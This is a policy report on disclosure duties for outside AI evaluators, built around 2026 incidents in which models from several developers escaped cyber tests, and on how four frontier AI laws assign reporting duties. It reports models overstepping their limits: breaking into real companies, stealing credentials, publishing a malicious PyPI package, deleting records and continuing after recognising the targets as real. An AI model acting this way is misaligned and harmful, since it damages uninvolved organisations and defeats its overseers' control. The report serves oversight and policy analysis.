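# Disclosure duties for outside firms that test AI models

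## Who tests AI models from outside, and whom they could be made to tell

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They do much of this testing themselves and give some of it to outside firms or bodies, which the industry calls third-party evaluators. These evaluators test what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have each worked with at least one.

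These tests can themselves cause damage. An evaluator that wants to know whether a model can hack has to let it try, usually inside a simulated network with no connection to anyone else's computers. In 2026, faulty tests at an evaluator called Irregular left such a connection open, and models from several developers broke into the systems of real organisations. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws requiring AI developers to report certain serious incidents to government. On their face, those duties fall on the developer. Whether the evaluator has to tell anyone is a separate question, which matters because the evaluator may be the only party that knows what happened.

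### How an outside test works

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave two reasons for using outside evaluators. They bring a wider range of test scenarios than the company could build alone, and their assessments are independent. Independence probably has some commercial value too, since a developer's own assurances do little to convince governments and customers that a model is safe.

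A test starts with scoping, when the developer and evaluator agree on the risk to measure. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular described a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get at sensitive data in a live database. Irregular and the developers it works with had both identified this as a realistic threat. The two sides also need to agree on the conditions of the test, such as whether the model may use the internet, which safeguards to switch off, who monitors the runs and when to stop. They have not always done so clearly. After the 2026 accidents, OpenAI (2026) listed all of those points for review in its dealings with outside testers, and Irregular promised a better process for documenting each test's set-up.

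Next the developer gives the evaluator access to the model, normally through an API, a connection over which the evaluator's software sends the model requests. The model may be unreleased, and for hacking tests the developer often turns off the safeguards that ordinary users would meet, to measure raw ability. Access varies between evaluators. For a mid-2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version of it and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers often share a single connection with a cap on usage, and some now have days for testing when they used to have weeks. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, also wants access to models' internal workings, because models increasingly recognise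 when someone is testing them.

The evaluator then builds the evaluation environment, meaning the computers and simulated network where the model will work. For the malicious-employee test, Irregular's engineers invented a named company and placed the target at internal addresses on Irregular's own network. The model received the name, the addresses and a goal. To reach the goal, it had to survey the invented company's systems, find and use private keys (secret codes that unlock a server), extract the data and try to avoid detection. Some tests deliberately include internet access, which Irregular argues is sometimes needed for realism because real attackers use the internet too. The developer may also contribute to this step. In the tests that went wrong for Anthropic, Irregular supplied the environment and Anthropic wrote the prompt, which told Claude that it had no internet access. Neither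 company noticed that this was false.

Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run the tests. In that time it runs at least thousands of simulations on the model due for release and on a baseline model for comparison. A single run can last hundreds of turns. Because the models are assigned to carry out attacks, the logs are full of them, and ordinary monitoring software flags most of the legitimate activity along with anything that has gone wrong. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in the run. An evaluator can therefore have an accident and not know about it for some time.

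After testing, the evaluator reports to the developer. The public usually sees a shorter version. The developer may summarise the results in a system card, the document it publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities and risks, and some evaluators publish their own summaries.

### Four kinds of outside tester

Irregular is a commercial security evaluator. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that it has offices in Israel and the United States. Its income from testing comes from the developers, which it calls its customers. They also seem to influence what it publishes, or at least when. Irregular withheld its own account of the 2026 accidents until all the customers involved had commented publicly, which it said was out of respect for their processes. A contract may have required the delay, or Irregular may have chosen it to maintain good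 relations with its customers.

METR, a non-profit, says it is funded mainly by donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months. It does accept free use of the companies' models. One METR investigation of OpenAI in 2026 used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California State Senate's website.

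Who controls publication of METR's work depends on the project. METR carried out its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, in 2023, under a non-disclosure agreement and had no "right or responsibility to disclose our findings to anyone outside the labs", according to its *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of the GPT-5.6 Sol report in June 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the text of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, though each could redact non-public information about itself. A developer can also shape a report by setting its scope. When OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to analyse its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how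 its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. METR stated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had made no unmarked redactions important to the conclusions.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which funds it. It has no paying customers to please, but it still needs developers to provide models before release. When models went beyond the limits of one of its tests in July 2026, the institute told OpenAI on 3 August and published its own account.

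Compliance auditors check whether a developer followed a law, a standard or its own stated procedures, and may never run the model. In *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, Buck calls this work evidence analysis and calls testing fact generation. He argues that the two need such different skills that one organisation should not necessarily do both. Some organisations do both anyway. METR, for example, tests models and has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. The clearest example of the auditor's role is in a 2026 Illinois law, which a California State Senate press release describes as the first in the United States to require third-party safety auditors. Developers normally hire and pay their auditors, and both the contract and the statute behind the audit affect what the public gets to read.

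### Findings and accidents

An evaluator could disclose findings about the model, for instance that it can carry out a network attack without help. It could also disclose incidents in its own operations, such as a model escaping the evaluation environment or a thief breaking into it.

METR has done the latter. In a security update of 31 August, METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier in the year, neither of which involved a model escaping a test. In March an attacker found a server that a researcher had accidentally left open, stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May METR exposed a database that turned out to contain some sensitive model data, though it believes the attackers probing its systems at the time did not access it. METR alerted the developer whose credits the thief had used. It also showed the update to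 several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response. METR said it published the update because others would find the information valuable. An evaluator can therefore disclose its own security failures and keep working. However, the public did not hear of the March theft for about five months, and METR and its partners bore the loss themselves.

The main reason to impose a disclosure duty on evaluators is that accidents can happen during tests. A developer that orders a test receives the findings, so a government that wants them can ask the developer. After an accident, the evaluator may hold the only logs, and it has a motive to keep quiet if it was at fault. Accidents can also harm companies that never agreed to take part in an AI test. Findings and accidents overlap somewhat, since a model that attacks a real company has also revealed something about how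 it behaves. But a duty to report the attack need not force the evaluator to publish everything else it learned about the model.

### Four recipients

The developer that ordered the test needs to know about an accident so that it can stop testing and search its own records. The evaluator's other clients may have had their models tested in the same faulty environment and need to check as well. A regulator can look for a pattern across companies. The injured party needs the news most urgently, so that it can change its passwords, work out what it lost and warn its customers. If the evaluator cannot tell whom the model harmed, a public notice may be the only way to reach them.

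An invented case shows how all four can be left uninformed. Northgate, a testing firm, runs the same simulated network for developers A, B and C, and a wrong setting leaves it open to the internet. During A's test, the model guesses a password at a real dental supplier and copies its customer list. A Northgate engineer notices two weeks later and corrects the setting. A receives the report it paid for, which covers what its model can do but doesn't mention the open connection. Northgate doesn't tell B and C, because explaining the fault would mean discussing A's unreleased model, so neither checks whether its own models reached the internet. The regulator relies on developers to report incidents, and A doesn't know there was one. The dental supplier never noticed the intrusion and keeps the same password.

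Telling one of them would not ensure that the others find out. If Northgate confesses to A, A may decide that a stolen customer list is not serious enough for the law to require a report, and may prefer not to write to the supplier. If Northgate tells the regulator in confidence, B and C may never learn that they should check their old logs.

Anthropic said that the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected the break-ins by its models. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined to say whether the same flaw had affected any other clients.

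### Why evaluators depend on goodwill

Outside evaluators can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access, and developers mostly do so voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. He attributed the short testing windows and limited access to the same cause.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California State Assembly, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what they were leaving unsaid, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a State Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies, CalMatters reported.

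METR has been unusually specific about how that pressure affects its work. In a note to the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote that it let any participant withdraw silently partway through because it needed good relations with companies. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. These concessions are modest, and METR stands by its conclusions, but it made them even though it takes no fees from the companies it assesses. A commercial evaluator could lose its income as well as its access. *Audit Cards* (2025) points out that developers also have strong incentives to game audits and to influence how others report them.

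Outside testers differ in how much they would lose if developers stopped working with them. Buck, who works at Redwood Research, says his organisation depends little on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that METR did without any company involvement, although an evaluator can only do this once a model is publicly available.

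Nearly all of this testimony concerns findings and how bluntly evaluators report them. Nobody quoted here admits to hiding an accident. The pressure to keep quiet about an accident would probably be at least as strong, since the news would embarrass both the client and the evaluator, but this is an inference, and METR's August post is some evidence against it.

The proposed remedies also deal mostly with independence. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares evaluators to the bond-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, which Anthropic has also endorsed. A panel that California's governor convened suggested licensing auditors and considering whether state officials, rather than the companies,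 should assign them work. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, cautions that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Pooled payment or state assignment could make an evaluator freer to publish what it finds, but neither would by itself require Northgate to call the dental supplier.

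## The 2026 test failures at Irregular and how the news came out

Something like the Northgate case happened in 2026. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations during tests that Irregular had built, and none of the five companies has said that it noticed at the time. Irregular did better than the invented firm in one respect, since it told other clients within days of learning about the fault. The developers informed the public one at a time over seven weeks, and Irregular's account left out the number of break-ins.

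### How the models got online

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of secret information, the "flag", on a machine in a simulated network and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The machines had live internet access, contrary to what Anthropic had told its models in the prompt. Anthropic also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag, so a model that failed to reach its simulated target had not been told to avoid trying elsewhere.

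A second mistake was that the name Irregular invented for the target company in one exercise matched the domain of a real website. Irregular said it normally checks invented names against existing companies but missed this company, which was not widely known. In most runs, the model kept to the simulated company's internal addresses, which were given in the instructions, but in a handful it targeted the real website.

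How the connection came to be open is less clear. Anthropic called the cause a "misconfiguration" in one place and a "misunderstanding" between the two companies in another. These could be different failures, since the first suggests that somebody set up the machines wrongly, while the second could mean that Irregular set them up with internet access, as it does for some tests, and the developer assumed there was none. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cited a source who leaned towards a misunderstanding. According to this source, the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how these "typically internet-enabled" evaluations would run. Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that internet access was unintentional.

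The difference affects how much the developers are to blame. If the two sides never settled whether a test would have internet access, the developer was as much at fault for not asking as Irregular was for not explaining. Anthropic seems to accept some of the blame, since it said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

### What Anthropic found in its records

The incidents came to light because of a separate accident at OpenAI. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and attacked Hugging Face. No outside evaluator was at fault in that breach. The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records for anything similar. It began on 23 July, found signs the same day that Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had found three incidents.

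Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. The three incidents spanned six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six affected the organisation whose name matched the invented company. In those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted passwords and other credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning in all four runs, but it never stopped for that reason.

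In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real.

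In a later assessment, Anthropic estimated that each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could both have caught the problem sooner by checking the connections beforehand, watching the logs in real time or reading the transcripts more thoroughly.

The July review also missed an incident. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, but the search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate. One contained a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to a summary of SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), the model gained administrator access, altered settings and read personal information. It had tried to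 abandon the task when it couldn't reach its intended target.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Like the first review, this one relied on an AI model to judge the transcripts, but it covered far more of them.

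Anthropic also revised some of what it had said in July. It wrote in the later assessment that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at its target. The July post mentioned access to the database but no deletion. In July, Anthropic had also said that its models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

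Anthropic was the most forthcoming of the four developers, but its first report left out an incident and some of the damage. A reporting duty that ended with the first report would have missed both. Anthropic also probably wouldn't have found the January break-in when it did if it hadn't been preparing for an outside investigation.

### What the other three developers disclosed

OpenAI published its account on 4 August, on a page that also covered an unrelated accident at the UK AI Security Institute. Irregular had notified OpenAI on 29 July. An OpenAI model had exploited a weakness in the real website that shared its name with the invented target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way. OpenAI did not give the date of the break-in or name the model. It wrote that "affected third parties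 were notified", but did not say who notified them or when.

OpenAI added that Irregular had discussed with it related incidents at other developers in the same test environment. Irregular was therefore willing to tell one client at least that another had had an accident. It evidently found a way around the confidentiality problem that kept Northgate silent, although OpenAI did not say how much detail it received.

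Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, after the news outlet The Information had reported it. Meta said it had learned of the incident from Irregular (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). The model, Muse Spark 1.1, had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. The Information also reported that the model had made changes to the victim's internal system, as Gold (2026) noted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta didn't mention these changes in its statement to reporters. It blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

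Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. One company had the same name as the invented target, and the model guessed a password to get in. It got into the other two using credentials it found in public online repositories. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said that the model had stopped in all three instances and that Google had made sure the three companies knew. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, a spokesperson also said that Google had notified authorities, but the article does not specify which ones.

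ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it did not need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. This reason is only partly convincing. The model did stop, but it had already entered three companies' systems. An announcement could also have helped people other than the victims, such as Irregular's other clients and anyone running similar tests.

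### Who found the fault first

The companies' accounts differ on who found the problem. OpenAI wrote that its testing partners had "identified" the incidents, and Meta's and Google's cases also seem to have come to light through Irregular. Irregular wrote on 14 August that it had found the problem "as part of our review". Anthropic said its own monitoring had detected the fault and that neither company had known about it before.

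The dates suggest that Anthropic found the fault first. It found its three incidents by 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular's earliest notice to another client with a published date went to OpenAI two days later. Irregular's post also supports this order, saying that it took steps to contain the issue "after working with one of our customers". Most likely, Anthropic found the fault, and Irregular then searched its own logs and found the cases at OpenAI and Meta and perhaps the ones at Google. If so, both Anthropic and Irregular could truthfully say that they had identified incidents.

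There is some room for doubt about Google because its incidents happened in May, and it has not said whether anyone there or at Irregular read the transcripts at the time. Anthropic's statement that Irregular didn't know about the fault before July is also second-hand. But no published account describes Irregular discovering the fault before Anthropic did.

The table shows what each company has disclosed about the order of events. Anthropic has two rows because it reported its fourth incident separately.

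| Developer | When it happened | Who found it | Who told whom | When the injured party heard | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Earliest in April 2026 | Anthropic, 23 to 24 July | Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July and had reached two of the three by 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, August | Not stated | Before Anthropic published; no date given | By 10 September, from Anthropic |
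| OpenAI | Not stated | Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August; no exact date given | 4 August, from OpenAI |
| Meta | Not stated | Apparently Irregular | Irregular told Meta, in late July by its own account | Not stated | 5 August, as Gold reported |
| Google | May 2026 | Not stated | Irregular told Google, in late July by its own account | By 18 September; no exact date given | 18 September, as The Business Times reported |

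After Anthropic found its incidents, the companies told each other fairly quickly. Anthropic told Irregular and the victims three days later, after a weekend, and Irregular told OpenAI two days after that. Anthropic published six days after finding the incidents, and OpenAI published six days after hearing from Irregular. Meta probably took five to nine days. If Irregular notified Google between 27 and 31 July, Google took 49 to 53 days to say anything in public, and did so only after a newspaper had the story.

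Much more time passed before anyone looked. The victims of the earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents weren't told for about three to four months. The January break-in took at least seven months to become public. Google's incidents went undisclosed for three and a half to four and a half months, until it confirmed them. Meanwhile, any affected organisation that hadn't noticed the intrusion had no reason to change its passwords.

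The published dates therefore suggest that, without a duty to check the logs, a rule giving Irregular a few days to report an incident after discovering it would have changed little before 27 July. After that date, a rule requiring a report to a regulator or a public notice could have brought Google's case to light several weeks earlier.

Anthropic's case also shows that a developer can find out what happened in a test without asking the evaluator. Anthropic held its own transcripts and could search them. OpenAI and Meta heard about their incidents from Irregular, which suggests that Irregular ran those tests and had the better records. A disclosure duty placed only on the developer would probably have worked better for Anthropic than for the other two.

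### One issue or several

On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any other clients were affected, and its spokesperson said the investigation was continuing. The spokesperson had said there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify when Martin asked whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed break-ins. Irregular also did not respond when he asked whether it was investigating possible further incidents.

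In September, Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. If so, it already knew about Google's incidents when it declined to answer. It may have owed Google confidentiality, and refusing to comment is better than denying there were others. Still, a reader in August could not have learned from Irregular that a fourth developer was involved.

Irregular published its own account a week later, on 14 August. It claimed to have waited for all the customers involved, which is hard to reconcile with Google's public silence for another five weeks. Later in the same account, Irregular wrote more cautiously that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures. Only the second statement is consistent with what Irregular later said about Google.

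Irregular's main defence was that the public disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". It traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario. Irregular put the rate of break-ins at fewer than 1 in 10,000 but did not say how many there were or how many simulations it had run, so readers can't calculate the total.

The defence has some merit. If several developers ran their models in the same faulty environment, fixing that environment deals with all of their cases. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that this makes the affair mainly a matter of how developers manage a supplier. It would have been a different kind of problem if four developers had independently lost control of their models.

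Irregular described a single scenario, but Anthropic said that each of its first three incidents arose in a different fictional scenario, and that only one involved the company with the matching name. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) pointed out this discrepancy. Irregular may have meant that one scenario accounted for most of the developers' disclosures, since its post concentrates on that case. Irregular did not explain where the PyPI package or the third break-in fit.

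Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a broader objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said. This seems right for disclosure, because each injured company needs to know about its own break-in, even if an engineer fixing the environment can treat the failures as one problem.

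Irregular offered three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, a domain that was not widely known, and the possibility that somebody registers a matching domain after the test has been designed. Woodward also complained that these imply different failures and that Irregular had not said which one applied. Which one applied affects the remedy, because repeated checks for new domains would help only if the real domain appeared after Irregular had built the test. He also thought Irregular's statement that it had no evidence of a breach at a customer could mislead, since its customers are the AI developers and the victims were other organisations. Without dates, named people responsible for the fixes or criteria for checking them, he said, "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

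Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec was unimpressed by Irregular's explanation that test logs are hard to monitor, and said this was the sort of problem to solve before selling the service. The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether it had notified the third parties. That may be out of date, because the post now includes a statement that Irregular "ensured that the affected parties were notified". It still doesn't specify the dates, the number of parties, or whether Irregular contacted any of them itself.

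The developers' own disclosures add up to nine break-ins, if each of Anthropic's incidents counts as one: four by Anthropic's models, three by Google's, and one each by OpenAI's and Meta's. That figure leaves out the 14 other systems that ran the PyPI package. There may be fewer than nine victims, because Irregular said that different models had targeted the same real domain, so one little-known organisation may have been broken into by models from several of these developers.

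At a conference in London on 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed the failures on human error and time pressure, Bloomberg reported. He said there had been "a misunderstanding due to an error" and that the controls meant to isolate the tests had not been set up as intended. His account combines the two explanations that Anthropic gave in July but leaves unclear who misunderstood what. The time pressure he mentioned is consistent with the short testing windows that Irregular described in August.

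Lahav also said that the fix was straightforward and that Irregular had solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". The break-ins took place over several months, so he presumably meant the day Irregular learned about them. If so, his account fits Irregular's earlier claim that it had resolved the issue before Anthropic published on 30 July. His account does not explain why nobody had noticed the problem since at least January, and Bloomberg noted that he had disclosed few technical details.

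### How the UK AI Security Institute reported its own accident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an accident in the week that Irregular was notifying its clients. AISI's test began on 25 July. It had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off some of the safeguards. It named the networks that the models were allowed to attack and some systems that were off limits. According to OpenAI, however, it had not explained how the models were allowed to use the open internet.

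On 28 July AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. The institute contained the activity within roughly an hour and began an investigation. It later reported that it had run the challenge 122 times and that in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reported that the most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute's technical report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), described the attempts as unsuccessful and said that no real-world harm had resulted as far as the institute knew.

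The public could read about the institute's accident by 4 August, a week after the institute detected it. The Record contrasted the institute's report with Irregular's. The institute had named the models, counted the incidents, given the times of detection, committed to an independent review and said it had notified the people and platforms affected. Evidently, an evaluator can publish this much about its own accident without waiting for every developer to disclose first.

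The comparison is somewhat unfair to Irregular. The institute found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs, and those are far easier to notice than actions that occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000. The attempts it reported had also failed, whereas the models of Irregular's clients had entered real systems and taken data. A company in that position has more reason to worry about lawsuits. Unlike the institute, Irregular also had customers to lose.

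The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity and one day before the news became public, whereas Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. The two evaluators differed more in what they told the public than in how quickly they informed the developer. A duty to notify clients would have affected the institute more than Irregular in this case.

### What is still unknown

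Irregular has not said whether any client besides these four was affected. In September it said it had notified all "relevant" developers, which suggests the notifications were complete, but it did not say how many there were. OpenAI and Meta have not dated their incidents, so it is unclear how long their victims went without a warning. Google has not said when it first knew, which matters because its model stopped in May and left a record that somebody could have read.

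It is also unclear who told the victims in most of these cases. Anthropic and Google each said that they had contacted the victims in their own cases. The statements from OpenAI and Irregular could mean that either company had done so. If models from several developers did break into the same organisation, it may have received several notices about what Irregular considers one incident, or each company may have assumed that another would notify it.

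METR's investigation may answer some of these questions about Anthropic. Its initial agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, whom Anthropic has allowed to share confidential information. Because the agreement is with Anthropic alone, the best source on the other developers is probably Irregular, which says it has reviewed all the relevant logs.

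## Whom the frontier safety laws bind

Irregular told its clients about the faulty tests in late July 2026. None of the four main laws on frontier AI required it to also tell a government. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each place the duty to report on the company that trains the model or puts it on the market, and a firm that only tests models is far from meeting any of their definitions. The laws do mention outside evaluators, but mostly to require developers to describe them or give them access.

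### The companies the laws name

California's SB 53 places the duty on a "frontier developer", defined as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish a frontier AI framework.

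Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. However, the laws in California, New York and Illinois allow civil penalties only against large frontier developers that fail to report.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of a frontier developer almost word for word. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original defined large developers by computing power. The amendment replaced this with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30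 million. Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which has the same thresholds and penalties.

The EU's AI Act applies to "providers", which Article 3 defines as people or bodies that develop a general-purpose AI model, or have one developed, and place it on the market under their own name. The duty to report serious incidents covers only providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act sets no revenue threshold. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above the compute threshold or include one below it, as METR notes in a guide to the four regimes.

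A provider can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter called the Code a "voluntary tool" in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website. The safety chapter is "only relevant for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter. Meta has not, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

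| Law | Who has the duty to report | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Maximum penalty | Date of effect | In force when the 2026 tests failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" | More than 10^26 operations | None for reporting; above $500 million for most other duties and for penalties | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
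| New York, RAISE Act | Same wording as California | Same as California | Same as California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | "a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" | Same as California | Same as California | Same as New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | No |
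| EU, AI Act | A "provider" that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market | More than 10^25 operations, though the AI Office can make exceptions | None | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes, but the Commission could not yet enforce it |

California's law took effect at the start of the year, so it applied to Anthropic when Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation in January. The European duties applied too, but the Commission could not yet enforce them when Irregular notified the developers.

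All four legislatures settled their definitions before any of these accidents became public. Illinois came closest in time. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and Anthropic began checking its records 17 days later. So the absence of a duty on evaluators doesn't show that anyone considered a case like Irregular's and decided against imposing a duty.

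### Applying the definitions to a testing firm

Northgate, the hypothetical testing firm, may well train small models, for example to search its logs for signs of trouble. None of them would need anywhere near 10^26 operations, so Northgate isn't a frontier developer in any of the three states.

An evaluator is most likely to come close to being a frontier developer by fine-tuning a model. A tester might train a model a little further so that it stops refusing requests, to find out what a determined attacker could do with it. The result would still be a frontier model, because SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run together with that used for later changes. But to be a frontier developer, a person must also have "used", or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The most natural reading is that Northgate would have to use that much itself,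 and a short period of fine-tuning would use far less. New York's law has the same condition.

Illinois has slightly looser wording. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", without specifying how much of that power the person used. A lawyer could perhaps argue that this includes someone who fine-tunes another company's model. That reading wouldn't cover Irregular on the known facts, since none of the companies has suggested that Irregular trained the models it tested.

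Northgate does run frontier models, and New York and Illinois both require a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it can "develop, deploy, or operate" one there. Both states allow a penalty of $1,000 a day if "any person" does these things without a statement on file "as required by this section". Although "any person" could include a testing firm if read alone, the section requires statements only from large frontier developers, so Northgate would have nothing to file. Even if a court disagreed, Northgate would have to file a registration form with its address and owners, not an accident report.

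A frontier developer can also act as an evaluator by testing a competitor's model. Its own models would make it a frontier developer under the laws, but it wouldn't have to report an accident in the test, because all three state laws require a developer to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If Google tested Anthropic's model on a faulty network and the model broke into a hospital's computers, any duty to report would belong to Anthropic, even if the network was Google's.

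The European definition is no easier for an evaluator to meet. Northgate hasn't developed a general-purpose model or placed one on the market. Fine-tuning a client's model for a test wouldn't change this, since Northgate doesn't offer the modified version to anyone. The definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted by METR, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

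The AI Act also has a category for deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority. Northgate is arguably a deployer when it runs a model in its simulated network. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants or assessing credit, to inform the provider and the authorities when they identify a serious incident. European law therefore does sometimes put a reporting duty on the user, but a general-purpose model taking part in a hacking exercise isn't a high-risk system.

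### Affiliates, agents and contractors

The three state laws define an affiliate as a person who controls another, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. They use the term to add up a developer's revenue. If a large developer bought Northgate, Northgate's revenue would count towards the developer's $500 million threshold, but Northgate wouldn't become a frontier developer just because its owner is one.

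New York and Illinois also define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". A developer and an evaluator who plan a test together might be such a group. To be covered, the group would still need to have trained the model, and the evaluator's role is to test it. The definition is also limited to nongovernmental organisations, which appears to exclude the UK AI Security Institute even if it trained a model.

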